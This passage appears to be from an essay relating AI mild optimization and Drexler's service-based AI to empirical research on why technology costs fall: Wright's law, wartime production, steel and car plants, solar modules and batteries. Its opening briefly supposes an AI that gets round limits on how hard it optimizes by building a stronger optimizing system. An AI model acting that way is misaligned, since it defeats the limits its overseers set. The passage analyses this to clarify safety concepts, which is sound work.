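K. Eric Drexler, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave the best-known account of how AI could advance without any one system optimizing on a grand scale. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) objected to treating advanced AI as a single mind pursuing a goal, and described AI systems as products of research and development that perform tasks. Shah (2019) summarizes the result as a large collection of services, each optimized for a bounded task such as translation or medical diagnosis. Improving AI is another set of such tasks, so services could automate it too, and progress could accelerate before anyone had built a general agent. In a 2018 talk of the same name, Drexler called this the short path to superintelligence and agents merely one of its products.

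The best argument for calling such a process mild is that nobody in it searches over combinations. A service that looks for a cheaper hinge compares hinges, so it can arrive at a bad combination of hinge and panel only by accident. A system that plans the whole airplane to minimize a single cost figure would find any combination that makes the figure misleadingly low, including those whose separate parts look worse. A chain of local choices reaches such a design only if every step scores better than the last. Bounded tasks also end, and people can inspect what a service has delivered before passing it on.

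Yudkowsky's definition supports the opposite conclusion, because it measures how small a target a process has hit, regardless of how many stages that took. Arbital's *Mild optimization*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, treats delegation the same way. Its example of mild optimization is an AI that, asked to paint one car pink, paints it and stops. If the AI instead builds a second system that optimizes hard, that system's optimizing power should count toward the AI's total, however little effort the building took. By the same reasoning, dividing a hard search among a thousand services would not make it mild, just as a wing that is too thin is equally dangerous whether one engineer thinned it or 70 engineers each took off 1%.

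But a large total is not alarming in itself, because almost everything people manufacture represents thousands of bits, and ordinary products are generally safe. Yudkowsky's post gives the Toyota Corolla as an example of an optimized object, and random arrangements of steel and rubber essentially never produce one. The total becomes worrying when much of the selection went into a flawed proxy and the resulting faults can combine. A quantilizer's guarantee fails in the same situation.

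Another objection is that skilled engineering steps were never weak. Yudkowsky observes that people give themselves little credit for solutions that seem obvious to them but would be very hard for a chimpanzee to find. An experienced engineer who compares ten ideas has already dismissed hundreds without noticing. If each idea is as good as the best of 1,000 random changes, choosing the best of ten represents about 13 bits of optimization instead of 3.3, and a thousand such choices represent about 13,000.

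This is a good reason not to call the history of engineering weak optimization. It weakens the quantilizer's guarantee less, because that guarantee measures harm relative to what ordinary engineers do and so takes their expertise as the starting point. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) makes the general point that measuring optimization requires a default distribution for comparison. A competent engineer optimizes strongly compared with random changes to the metal, but hardly at all compared with other competent engineers.

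The purpose of the hidden selection also matters. An engineer who never proposes a panel that would buckle is selecting for airplanes that work, not just for the cost figure on the test sheet. An AI system that learned engineering by imitating such people would inherit much of that selection. If it instead learned by trial and error against a test score, its suggestions would already be heavily selected for that score, and picking one of ten modest suggestions would add 3.3 bits to thousands of uncounted bits.

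## Cost records of many technologies and the test provided by wartime production

To learn how common it is for products to grow steadily cheaper, and why their costs fall, researchers need records of many technologies and tests that a wrong cost formula would fail. J. Doyne Farmer, a complexity scientist at the University of Oxford, and several groups of colleagues have assembled many of these records and run many of these tests.

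### Forecasting years that have already passed

In hindcasting, a researcher uses a cost record up to some year to forecast later costs, then compares the forecast with what happened. A formula that merely fitted noise will forecast the later years poorly.

Nagy and colleagues tested six forecasting formulas on the past costs of 62 technologies, from chemicals and transistors to beer, with 10 to 39 years of annual data for each. The formulas were Wright's law, Wright's law with a one-year delay, Moore's law, Goddard's formula, and two combinations of the simpler ones. Goddard's formula uses only the current year's production, as if all savings came from economies of scale. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, and Moore's law came close. Goddard's formula did worse a few years ahead, which Nagy and colleagues take as a sign that learning reduces costs beyond the effect of scale. The combination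 of Wright's and Moore's laws fitted the earlier years well but forecast the later ones so badly that they left it out of the final comparison.

"Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress" measures each error as the gap between the logarithms of the forecast and actual costs. The square root of this gap grew by about 0.025 for each additional year ahead. Using data up to 2009, the paper forecast that household solar electricity would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a typical error range of 3 to 12 cents, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11. The uncertainty is thus a factor of two either way after 11 years and about five after 21. Errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between forecasting formulas.

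Farmer and Lafond worked out how large the errors ought to be. In their model, the logarithm of cost changes each year by a fixed average amount plus a random shock, and the shocks never wash out. To forecast, they averaged the last five yearly changes and extended that rate from the latest cost. This gave them 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies, up to 20 years ahead. Two things go wrong in such a forecast. New shocks accumulate, and the measured average rate is itself slightly off, which matters more the further ahead one looks. For a forecast τ years ahead from m yearly changes, the expected squared error is proportional to

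τ + τ²/m

With m = 5 this comes to 1.2 for one year, 30 for ten years and 100 for twenty. The typical error is the square root of this, so it is about five times as large at ten years as at one, and nine times as large at twenty. The actual errors grew in this way, though their squares were about twice the predicted size. Farmer and Lafond could explain the difference by assuming that good years tend to follow good years and bad years tend to follow bad ones. In forecasts more than 11 years ahead, costs seemed to fall a little more slowly than predicted.

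Technologies whose costs fell faster also had larger yearly cost shocks. In Farmer and Lafond's fitted line, a technology whose cost falls by 10% a year has shocks of about 10%, and one whose cost falls by 50% a year has shocks of about 40%. They had no reason to expect this beforehand, but suggest that investment in technology may trade risk against return, or that rapid improvement amplifies fluctuations.

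Starting from the 2013 solar module price of $0.82 per watt and an average decline of 10% a year, their method implies a price of about $0.30 in 2023. Modules cost about $0.26 that year, according to Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* Expert forecasts have had larger errors in both directions. For several decades, experts' forecasts of nuclear power costs in the United States were too low by a factor of about three. The review *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024) describes a 2021 comparison on six energy technologies, in which expert judgment and formulas based on Moore's and Wright's laws all tended to predict slower cost declines than occurred.

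### Why the two laws give the same forecast

Wright's law and Moore's law blame different things for the decline, so it's odd that they forecast about equally well. Devendra Sahal explained why in 1979. Suppose cumulative production x grows exponentially at rate g a year, from a starting value x₀:

x(t) = x₀ · e^(gt)

In this notation Wright's law is C = B · x⁻ʷ, where B is a constant. Substituting the first formula into the second gives

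C(t) = B · x₀⁻ʷ · e^(−wgt)

Everything before the exponential is constant, so cost falls at the steady rate wg a year. This is Moore's law in the broad sense.

Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) report in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* that cumulative production of solar modules grew at a rate of g = 0.318 a year, doubling every 2.2 years. The experience exponent was w = 0.380, so the price fell 23% with each doubling. Multiplying g by w gives a rate of price decline of 0.121, or about 11% a year, which matches the rate measured from prices alone.

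Lafond and colleagues tested Wright's law on 51 technologies, using the same kind of hindcast as Farmer and Lafond. Their forecasts used the true future production figures, which no real forecaster would have, but Wright's law still did only slightly better than Moore's law.

Booms and slumps in production do little to distinguish the laws, because they barely change cumulative production. A factory that has already made 10,000 units and makes 1,000 this year instead of 1,200 ends up with a total less than 2% lower. Lafond and colleagues calculate that when production grows by about 10% a year, the growth of the cumulative total fluctuates only about a fifth as much as the growth of production.

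A learning rate can be misleading when production grows slowly. For neoprene rubber, Lafond and colleagues found w = 1.447, a learning rate of 63% per doubling of cumulative production. But cumulative production was growing by only 1.5% a year, so a doubling would take 46 years, and the record covers 13. Over those 13 years, costs fell by about 2% a year while cumulative production rose by about a fifth. The 63% is therefore an extrapolation, and it is hard to believe that a fifth more experience caused the whole decline in costs.

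Moore's and Wright's laws will give different forecasts when production growth changes. If solar and wind kept spreading at their present rates, they would supply all useful energy by about 2036, so Baumgärtner and Farmer expect growth to slow before then. They forecast a median cost of solar electricity in 2050 of about $8 per megawatt-hour under Moore's law, and $12 to $15 under Wright's law with plausible scenarios for slower growth. They consider it an open question which law will forecast better.

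### Costs that stopped falling

Some technologies improve for decades and then stop. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (McNerney, Farmer and Trancik, 2010) breaks down the cost of electricity from American coal plants between 1882 and 2006. The first plants turned less than 3% of the energy in coal into electricity. Engineers raised average efficiency more than tenfold over eighty years, but it then stayed at 32–34% for the next fifty. Typical designs have a theoretical limit of about 46%, and further increases in steam temperature and pressure bring smaller and smaller gains while requiring more expensive materials.

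The cost of building coal-fired power plants fell from 1902 to 1970, then rose until 1990, at least partly because of pollution controls. The earlier figures had left out much of the harm that smoke did to other people. Coal prices showed no trend, which is typical of a traded commodity because traders would profit from any predictable change. McNerney, Farmer and Trancik conclude that even if plants became cheaper to build again, the price of coal would limit how far the cost of electricity could fall.

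Baumgärtner and Farmer find a cost floor for wind power too. The cost of turbines has fallen by about 4% a year since 1980, but the other costs of a wind farm, such as installation, have not fallen in almost three decades of data. A plausible reason is that turbines became cheaper per unit of power largely by getting bigger, which makes them harder to install. As turbines get cheaper, the other costs make up more of the total, so further improvement in turbines reduces it less. If these trends continue, wind electricity will cost about $43 per megawatt-hour in 2050 and never fall much below $35. For solar, by contrast, module costs and the remaining costs have both fallen by about 12% a year.

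These studies include few products that never became cheaper, partly because of how researchers built the databases. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not fallen by a statistically significant amount, including crude oil, gasoline, corn, refined sugar and nuclear electricity. They disclosed this, and did it because they wanted to know how predictable improvement is among technologies that improve. Lafond and colleagues then began with the remaining 53. The original collection was already lopsided, because it came largely from published experience curves, and many of its chemicals came from a single book that the Boston Consulting Group published in 1972. Lafond and colleagues warn of a strong sample bias and think the traditional 20% learning rate was almost surely a symptom of it too.

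Researchers would seldom plot an experience curve for a product that competent engineers refined for years without making it any cheaper, and a product abandoned after three years could not have met the ten-year minimum that Nagy and colleagues set. These studies support the claim that improving technologies tend to improve steadily, but they do not measure how likely steady engineering effort is to improve a new technology.

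### Cheap goods sell more

Even a perfect correlation between experience and cost leaves the direction of cause unclear. Buyers want more of a product when its price falls, so lower cost can produce higher output as easily as the reverse. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, explain the trouble with a model by the economist William Nordhaus, in which the exponent that a researcher measures is

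w = (a + bd)/(aε + d)

Here a is the yearly rate at which cost falls for reasons other than experience, b is the true effect of experience, d is the yearly growth in demand from causes other than price, and ε is the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%.

Suppose nobody learns anything from production, so b = 0. Better materials and machines, developed elsewhere, lower the cost by 5% a year. Sales rise by 1% for every 1% off the price, and rising incomes add another 10% a year. Output and cumulative production then both grow by 15% a year. The measured exponent is 5/15, or one third, which gives a learning rate of 21%, almost exactly the classic 20%, even though none of the cost reduction came from production experience.

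In ordinary data, a statistical model that includes both experience and a steady trend over time cannot reliably show how much of the cost decline each explains, because cumulative production grows as a smooth exponential. The two explanations look almost the same, so small changes in method change the estimates greatly. Separating them requires data from a period when buyers cared little about price and production did not grow smoothly.

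### Production for the Second World War

American war production came close to meeting both conditions. Defense spending rose almost thirtyfold between 1940 and 1942. In March 1942 the War Production Board, the agency that coordinated the effort, cut its criteria for placing contracts to three. Speed of delivery ranked first, and price was not included. Orders depended on the course of the war, so production climbed steeply, leveled off and then fell.

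Ford began producing the M-20 armored car in May 1943. Output reached 400 a month by September and had dropped sharply by the spring of 1944. Labor per car fell more or less continuously throughout, whereas economies of scale alone would have pushed it back up when monthly output shrank.

Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer collected three sets of data. The first has 152 monthly series of labor hours per unit, covering 124 aircraft series, five types of ship and 23 Ford products, mostly motor vehicles. The second has an early and a late unit cost for 523 military products, partly from a formerly classified handbook that Greenwald found in the US National Archives. The third has price indices for contracts placed by branches of the War Department. For each set, they estimated how much of the decline in labor hours, costs or prices was associated with experience and how much with a steady trend over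 time.

| Data | Average fall per month | Learning rate after allowing for the trend | Share of the fall that the trend explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labor hours, 152 series | 6.6% | 14% | 33% |
| Unit costs, 523 products | 0.8% | 4% | 60% |
| Contract prices by branch | 0.8% | 7% | 54% |

*Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022) and its earlier version both concluded that experience and outside progress contributed about equally to the fall in costs. The monthly rate of production had almost no effect of its own.

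One version of the analysis of labor hours, with experience as the only explanatory variable, gives a learning rate of 20%, the classic figure. The rate falls to 14% in the version that uses month-to-month changes and allows for a trend, and to 4% for the full unit costs of a broad range of products. A learning rate based on the aircraft industry's labor hours is therefore a poor guide to how total costs change elsewhere.

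The estimates are rougher than the table suggests. Nobody knows how much experience factories had before the war, so Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer had to approximate it. American industry had built about 60,000 aircraft before the war and built about 300,000 during it, so they assumed that prior experience with every model equaled a fifth of its wartime output. For the P-61 Black Widow, with 680 built, that meant 136 aircraft. Other plausible assumptions often raise the share of the time trend, though not beyond about 70%. In the contract prices, the weakest of the three data sets, the effect of experience disappeared when they allowed each branch its own trend.

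"Experience" and "trend" are also broad labels. The trend covers anything that would have happened without the product, such as better machine tools or knowledge from other industries. Experience covers anything that grows with output, including research aimed at the product, for which the researchers had no monthly spending figures.

### Equipment, scale and pressure

Other studies of particular wartime plants give learning a smaller role. American shipyards built large numbers of Liberty ships, a standard cargo vessel, with rapidly falling labor hours. Rapping, in 1965, attributed this to learning by workers and organizations. Thompson, in 2001, found better figures for the yards' capital and concluded that the gains in labor productivity came mostly from added capital, so higher spending on capital offset some of the apparent saving in labor. This may also partly explain why labor hours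 fell about eight times as fast as unit costs in the wartime data, although the data on hours come overwhelmingly from aircraft, an industry that was improving fast.

Mishina studied the Boeing plant in Seattle that built the B-17 bomber, and he also accounted for capital. Productivity there stopped growing once the plant scaled down production, although cumulative output was still rising, so he rejected cumulative production as the source of the savings. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer reply that this does not hold across their data, and the M-20 is a clear counterexample. Because the B-17 is one product in one plant, the broader data deserve more weight on whether experience matters in general, but they do not show that it mattered in Seattle.

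*Learning by Necessity* (Ilzetzki 2023) found reverse causality in the wartime aircraft records. The aircraft lines that had built the most by May 1945 were already more productive 16 months earlier. In a standard learning-curve analysis, the lines that gained more experience had been more productive than the others throughout the preceding year, and their lead did not grow afterwards. The military had sent orders to plants that it expected to deliver.

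To get around this, Ilzetzki used shifts in military strategy, since overall demand for fighters has little to do with the efficiency of any one fighter plant. In 1943, for example, demand for fighters surged as commanders came to believe that bombers needed escorts, a view that took firm hold after 60 of 376 bombers were lost in a raid on Schweinfurt. Ilzetzki predicted demand for each production line from the output of all the other lines in the country making the same broad type of aircraft. Each 1% of extra demand raised output per hour by about a third of a percent within a year.

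The gain was 60% to 100% larger in plants that were already using their machines or workers intensively at the start of the war. Ilzetzki calls this learning by necessity. A plant with idle shifts can meet a new order by running longer, but a plant already at capacity has to find a better method. The busier plants contracted out more of their work and controlled absenteeism better. Some evidence from newspapers and company reports also suggests that high demand led plants to adopt new production methods only if they were short of capacity.

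Ilzetzki measured a response to current orders and could hardly separate it from the effect of accumulated experience, since the two are almost the same after accounting for earlier output. But his results make it unlikely that improvement comes from repetition alone, and people in those plants had a pressing reason to look for improvements.

### What a smooth record hides

Yearly cost figures cannot directly show whether progress came from many tiny changes or a few large ones, but forecast errors offer an indirect clue. If occasional breakthroughs drove progress, costs would sometimes fall far more than usual, and forecasts would have more extreme errors than ordinary random shocks can explain. Farmer and Lafond looked for this pattern and found little sign of it.

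This is some evidence against very rare, very large leaps, but only weak evidence that the steps were small. The records average over whole industries and years, so jumps at different firms or in different parts blend together, as they do in models of trial and error. Several substantial improvements a year would therefore not be visible in the records. Each forecast rests on only five yearly changes, so one should expect many large errors anyway.

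Wartime aircraft plants made at least one large change, moving from building airplanes almost by hand to production lines with standard, interchangeable parts. Because the plants did not all switch at the same time, even a change this large can look gradual in industry-wide figures.

The figures also depend on the unit of output. From January 1942, hours worked and factory floor space in the aircraft industry both grew by a factor of about 2.5, while the number of aircraft built per month grew by a factor of about 3.5. Ilzetzki puts the resulting productivity gain at 35%. Measured by aircraft weight, the gain is roughly 250%, because the airplanes were getting heavier. Both figures omit some of the labor, because separate centers modified the factories' standardized airplanes to military specifications, and the factories' reports don't include the hours worked there.

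The records also don't show who chose the improvements. The military picked the models and set the schedules, managers reorganized the shops, and foremen and workers presumably settled much of the rest. Since speed came first and most aircraft contracts reimbursed a plant's costs, many of these people were probably trying to deliver sooner, and lower cost was a side effect. Nobody wrote down how many proposals they rejected, so a wartime cost curve can't be used to calculate the bits of selection behind it.

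## Where the savings came from inside factories and products

Economists with access to a single plant's logs can see when output rose, which stage of the work sped up and what managers had just changed, details that are blurred in industry-wide cost records. Engineers can study a single product in nearly as much detail by calculating how much each feature adds to its cost. Neither method identifies every improvement, but together they show much more than an experience curve can about how large the improvements were and where they came from.

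### A steel furnace that nearly doubled its output

Hendel and Spiegel (2014), in *Small Steps for Workers, a Giant Leap for Productivity*, followed a melt shop, the part of a steelworks that melts scrap, from January 1997 to September 2008. The shop made only steel billets for reinforcing bars. It kept the same furnace, ran day and night, and lost almost no workers, so the usual explanations for rising output hardly apply. Average daily production still rose from 321 tons in 1997 to 613 tons in 2008, an increase of 91%.

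The shop melts scrap in batches called heats. Its output depends on the share of the time it is running, the number of heats it completes per day of running, and the tons of steel in each heat. Between 1997 and 2008, running time rose from 78% to 96%, heats from 17.3 to 23.7 a day, and steel per heat from 23.6 to 26.9 tons. These increases multiply:

1.225 × 1.37 × 1.139 = 1.91

Running time rose because the shop stopped less for maintenance. In 1997 it stopped one day a week, and by 2001 only about eight hours every two weeks. Managers had also given workers more freedom to deal with problems themselves.

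Hendel and Spiegel looked for the causes of the overall gain by checking for jumps in output after shutdowns that probably brought new equipment, and after changes to a bonus scheme that the shop introduced in 2001. Equipment accounted for about 15% of the gain and the bonuses for another 18%. The bonuses seem to have made the crew work faster, or "run rather than walk", as managers put it. They also seem to have cut running time by nearly five percentage points, perhaps because the faster pace caused more breakdowns.

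The remaining two thirds of the gain had no identified cause. It amounts to 4.12% more output a year, or 3.06% a year in value added, which is the value of output minus the cost of scrap, electricity and other materials.

Managers of steel melt shops attributed the improvement to tweaking. A thicker furnace lining lets the shop run more heats (batches of steel) before the lining has to be replaced, but leaves less room for scrap. A longer electric arc melts the scrap faster but can damage the lining. More scrap per heat yields more steel but may break the electrodes. The best balance differs between melt shops even when they have identical equipment, so each crew has to find its own by trial and error.

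Hendel and Spiegel acknowledge that they have no direct evidence that tweaking caused the growth. They infer it from the managers' many stories of small improvements and from the gradual rise in output. They do not report how many tweaks worked or failed. If each successful tweak had added 1% to output, about 48 of them, or roughly four a year, would have produced the whole unexplained rise.

The share for equipment may be too low. It is a net figure, the gains of 96 tons a day after three shutdowns minus a loss of 51 tons after a fourth. The method also attributes only the immediate jump in output to new equipment. If a crew needs a year to get the most out of a new transformer, the later gains count as unexplained. Hendel and Spiegel think that new equipment does need a period of adjustment.

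Their estimates also imply that about four fifths of the unexplained growth came before July 2001, a period for which they had only monthly figures. For the later period they had daily figures, and changes in equipment and bonuses account for about three quarters of the rise. Tweaking may have slowed by then, or daily figures for the early years might also have revealed more specific causes.

Hendel and Spiegel also found that the shop's cumulative output did not explain the growth once they allowed for a steady trend. They concluded that the shop had improved through active experiment and not through repetition alone. But their test is weak, because cumulative output and time rose together, as they do in most cost records. Their estimate of the experience exponent is 0.23, with a standard error of about 0.49. That is compatible both with no learning from repetition and with the classic learning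 rate of 20%, an exponent of 0.32.

The crew was limited in what it could try. The chief executive told the economists that "in the steel industry you cannot invent anything" and that a steelmaker must follow the equipment manufacturer's specifications. An early attempt to improve how the crew loaded scrap into the furnace had ended in an accident. The manufacturer's engineers had thus ruled out many options before the crew began to choose, and the output figures don't reflect this.

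### Rival explanations for the Horndal effect

Economists call growth of this kind the Horndal effect, after a Swedish steelworks where output per hour of work rose by about 2% a year between 1935 and 1950, or about 35% in total, without significant new investment. Erik Lundberg described the case in 1961, and a year later Kenneth Arrow used it as an example of learning from experience in an influential theory of economic growth.

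Later researchers were less sure. As Hendel and Spiegel recount, Mats Genberg reexamined Horndal in 1992 and attributed the gains to minor equipment alterations, changes in organization and greater effort by workers. Researchers also disagree about why productivity grew at a textile mill in Lowell, Massachusetts, between 1835 and 1856. Paul David attributed the growth to learning, William Lazonick and Thomas Brush to social factors and better relations between managers and workers, and James Bessen to a switch to more experienced workers.

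These explanations imply different limits on how long improvement can last. When one crew finds a better way to load a furnace, the next crew can use it and build on it. Greater effort raises output without improving the method, and people can't work 2% harder every year for decades. A plant's output figures alone aren't enough to tell the explanations apart.

Training can also have large effects. At India's largest rail mill, output per shift rose by 28% between 2000 and 2003. Sanghamitra Das and colleagues attributed more than half of the increase to training in how to avoid mistakes and malfunctions.

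### A car plant's first year with a new model

Levitt, List and Syverson (2012), in *Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing*, studied a car assembly plant that had just redesigned its model, rearranged its assembly line and reorganized its workers into teams. The plant's software recorded problems at several hundred operations for each of about 190,000 cars. Average defects per car fell from about 70 to about 20 in the first eight weeks, and to about 10 by the end of the year. The paper's introduction gives the eight-week decline as more than 80%, although these averages imply about 70%.

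Wright's law fits the data well when defects replace cost. Each doubling of cumulative production reduced defects by about 19%. Defects fell quickly because the plant was just starting up, so its cumulative production grew a hundredfold in eight weeks, or between six and seven doublings.

Much of the knowledge gained at the plant did not depend on the particular workers who gained it. A second shift started seven weeks after the first, with new workers who had spent one week watching the job. Its defect rate was lower than the first shift's from the start. Stations that caused many defects by day also tended to cause many at night, although different people worked there. Levitt and colleagues estimated that holding absences at the level of the plant's better days would have reduced defects by only about 1%. They concluded that most of this knowledge lay in the plant's equipment and organization.

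One routine shows how knowledge could move from people into the plant. Workers wrote problems on their team's whiteboard, and about every two weeks managers fixed those they could solve cost-effectively. Workers thus proposed improvements and managers chose among them. The managers seem to have optimized only mildly, since they picked from a short list of known faults instead of searching for whatever would lower the defect count most.

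Workers could have lowered the defect count simply by reporting fewer problems. Levitt and colleagues checked this using inspectors' thorough examinations of 15 to 20 randomly chosen finished cars a day. The inspectors' scores improved by about 70% in the first eight to ten weeks, and the most serious faults declined fastest. Cars with more recorded defects also cost the company more in warranty repairs, about 48 cents per defect. The improvement was therefore real, at least for faults that inspectors or owners noticed within a few months.

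The fall in defects was also mostly a recovery from problems the redesign had created. At the end of the previous model year, after six years of building the old model, the plant had a much lower defect rate than when it started building the new one, and the rate had hardly changed for a year. The plant introduced a second version of the new car 17 weeks after the first and a third 13 weeks after that, and both began with high defect rates. At the end of the year, the third version still had about twice as many defects as the other two.

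The worst fifth of the stations caused more than 80% of all defects, so fixing a few bad stations removed far more defects than fixing many good ones. But good and bad stations improved by similar percentages, which suggests that the plant improved nearly everywhere at once.

### Small changes from laboratories

Whiteboard fixes are a by-product of making cars, but companies in other industries assigned specialists to look for small improvements. Two well-known studies of chemical manufacturers examined how much this mattered.

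In his 1965 book on DuPont's rayon plants, Samuel Hollander found that minor technical changes had together reduced costs more than major ones. Gavin Sinclair, Steven Klepper and Wesley Cohen studied a large maker of specialty chemicals in *What's Experience Got to Do with It?* (2000). They also found that small changes to the production process accounted for most of the savings, but traced these changes mainly to research and related work. A company has more reason to do such research on a chemical that it expects to sell in large quantities. Costs can therefore fall fastest for the products with the most output even if nobody learns anything from repetition.

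The size of an improvement is separate from its origin. A chemist who spends a month in the laboratory to raise a reaction's yield by 1% has made an incremental improvement through deliberate research. In studies that divide savings between research and practice, a large share for research therefore does not mean that the individual improvements were large.

### Taking the cost of a solar module apart

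Jessika Trancik's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) developed a way to divide a product's cost decline among engineering causes. In *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules* (2018), Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik applied it to solar modules, whose cost fell from $29.07 per watt in 1980 to $1.08 in 2012, in 2015 dollars.

They started from an equation for the cost of one watt. In simplified form it is

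cost per watt = (silicon + other materials + factory costs) / (watts per module × yield)

Factory costs include labor, electricity, maintenance and equipment. Each doubling of plant size lowers them by about 17% per module. Each part of the equation contains quantities that engineers can measure, such as the thickness of the silicon wafers and how efficiently a module turns sunlight into electricity.

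All these quantities changed at once, so their effects don't simply add up. Suppose a module needs half as much silicon and the price of silicon also halves. The silicon bill falls from $100 to $25. Whichever change is counted first appears to save $50 and the other $25, so the order would determine which looks more important. The method avoids this by dividing the saving in proportion to the logarithm of each change. Both factors halved, so each gets credit for $37.50.

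In general, if a part of the cost falls from C₁ to C₂ while one quantity that it is proportional to falls from r₁ to r₂, the saving credited to that quantity is

(C₁ − C₂) × ln(r₁/r₂) / ln(C₁/C₂)

A more efficient module spreads its whole cost over more watts, so efficiency lowers every part of the cost per watt. Module efficiency rose from 8% in 1980 to 13% in 2001. This saved about $6 per watt across silicon, other materials and factory costs, out of a total decline of $25 per watt in those years.

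No single cause dominated over the whole period from 1980 to 2012. Efficiency accounted for 23% of the decline, cheaper non-silicon materials for 21%, lower silicon prices for 16% and the use of less silicon for 14%. Larger wafers and larger plants each contributed 11%, and better yield 7%. The remaining category, general changes in factory costs, raised costs slightly. Kavlak and colleagues suggest that this even spread may help explain why costs fell so steadily, which is consistent with the models in which many parts improve side by side.

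The percentages are shares of the total dollars saved, and almost 90% of those savings came by 2001. Later savings therefore count for little in the total, although costs fell by another factor of nearly four between 2001 and 2012. Growth in plant size was the largest cause of that later decline, accounting for 36% of it, compared with 8% of the earlier decline. The typical plant had grown from making 13 megawatts of modules a year to making 1,000.

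Kavlak and colleagues then assigned each engineering cause to research, economies of scale or practice. Ziegler, Song and Trancik (2021) did the same for batteries in *Determinants of lithium-ion battery technology cost decline*.

| | Solar modules, 1980–2012 | Lithium-ion cells, late 1990s to early 2010s |
|---|---|---|
| Cost at start and end | $29.07 to $1.08 per watt | about $810 to $210 per kilowatt-hour |
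| Research, public and private | 59% | 54% |
| Economies of scale | 22% | nearly 30% |
| Practice | 7% | 2% |
| Other causes | 12% | 14% |

Practice has a small share partly because Kavlak and colleagues defined it narrowly. They counted an improvement as practice only if it was incremental and came from repeated, routine manufacturing. They counted work on an experimental production line as research. The entire 7% share for solar modules is the saving from better yield, which they judged to be mainly a result of practice.

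Kavlak and colleagues acknowledge that practice may also have helped to make wafers larger and reduce the use of silicon. If practice were responsible for all of both changes, it and research would each account for about a third of the decline. That is an extreme assumption. Other plausible ways of assigning the savings did not change their conclusions about which causes mattered most, but the figure for practice still depends more on judgment than on measurement.

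The research category is also broad. It includes work by government laboratories, universities and company engineers who adjusted a pilot line, and it does not measure the size of each advance.

### Fitting more into the same battery

Ziegler and colleagues compared cells of one standard size, a cylinder 18 millimeters wide and 65 millimeters long, so they would not mistake a change in the product for a saving. They drew on about 280 sources, including reports by researchers who had cut open commercial cells and weighed the contents.

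An increase in the charge a cell could hold accounted for 38% of the decline, more than any other cause. A cell of this size held 1.7 ampere-hours in the late 1990s and 3.1 in the early 2010s. The active material in the cathode, the battery's positive electrode, came to store nearly 30% more charge per gram, and manufacturers fitted 40% more of it into each cell. To make room, they used thinner metal foils and separators and coated the foils more thickly.

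A cheaper cathode accounted for another 18%, partly because manufacturers replaced some of the expensive cobalt with nickel, manganese and aluminum. Larger plants and lower general factory costs together contributed 14%, though the available data are consistent with anything from 1% to 26%. The estimate of the charge effect was much less uncertain, with a range of 34% to 43%.

Storing more charge in each cell required compromises, like those at the steel furnace. Coating thickness is limited, so manufacturers used about 31% more foil, which raised costs by about 2.5%. Because the parts share a fixed volume, engineers can't judge a thinner separator or a denser coating by its price alone.

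Cost per kilowatt-hour also measures only part of what buyers want from a battery. Ziegler and colleagues chose to compare only cells designed to store as much energy as possible, excluding designs for power tools and most other uses, where rapid discharge may matter more. The 74% decline therefore covers only the cost of energy capacity and does not show how other qualities changed.

### How many steps, and how large

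Many researchers assume that progress in factory-made goods consists mainly of small steps, but few researchers have tried to count those steps. Atouife and Jenkins (2026), for example, assume in *The structure of technological learning* that cost reductions in mass-produced technologies come mainly from incremental innovations in processes and design.

*Nature of innovations affecting photovoltaic system costs* (Kavlak, Klemun and colleagues, 2025) identifies 81 innovations that have lowered the cost of home solar systems since 1970, drawing on the technical literature and consultations with industry experts. They cover modules, the inverters that convert the modules' current for household use, and installation, and range from better ways of growing silicon crystals to fast-track building permits.

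If all 81 innovations had acted on modules and had together caused the entire 27-fold decline in module costs between 1980 and 2012, each would have reduced costs by about 4% on average. If only half of them had affected modules, the average would be about 8%. These figures are illustrations, not estimates, because larger plants and cheaper silicon caused part of the decline, which lowers the average, and some innovations surely mattered much more than others. But they suggest that the typical named innovation had a modest effect and that a few dozen such innovations can together reduce costs substantially.

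The authors say that their list of 81 innovations is not exhaustive, and they chose what to treat as one innovation. For example, the Czochralski method, which grows a single crystal by pulling it slowly out of molten silicon, is one entry, although it took several separate improvements, including changes to the rod that pulls the crystal. Counting every such change would produce a much longer list of smaller steps.

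Solar power may therefore have become cheaper through "thousands of small refinements," but nobody has shown that it did. A 27-fold decline requires only about 330 successive reductions of 1%, and the nearly fourfold decline in battery costs requires about 135. Thousands of refinements would have been necessary only if most were much smaller than 1% or if many canceled out.

Not all of the savings came from refinements. Building a 1,000-megawatt plant where 13 megawatts used to be typical is a large investment decision, even if every machine in the plant is ordinary. By the relationship Kavlak and colleagues used, the growth in plant size between 2001 and 2012 alone cut factory costs per module by more than 60%. The price of silicon, which fell from $126 a kilogram in 1980 to $26 in 2012, depended largely on other companies.

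A product's performance can also change in ways that cost figures don't show. Kavlak and colleagues started the period of their 2018 analysis in 1980 because by then most solar modules were for use on the ground, which required less quality and reliability than use in space. Part of the 2,330-fold decline in prices since 1956 therefore probably came from these lower requirements.

### Steps borrowed from other industries

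Some of the solar industry's improvements came from outside it. Until the mid-2000s it relied mainly on silicon wafers that chipmakers had rejected, and it used the chip industry's methods for growing and slicing crystals. In their 2018 study, Kavlak and colleagues estimated that at most roughly 23% of the savings came from outside the solar industry. They got this limit by adding up the savings from silicon prices, wafer size and general factory costs, all of which outside developments had affected.

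The true share could be higher, because the 23% leaves out savings from using less silicon. Wire saws, which slice silicon with less waste, came partly from other industries, and Santa Fe Institute's *Wide range of innovations contributed to costs of photovoltaic systems* cites them as an innovation that improved material use. Counting all the silicon savings as borrowed would raise the figure to about 37%, although some of them certainly came from the solar industry's own work. Ideas from elsewhere may also have contributed to efficiency gains. The 2025 study does not put a percentage on borrowing, but it describes solar power as part of an "ecosystem" of advancing technologies, especially semiconductors and electronics.

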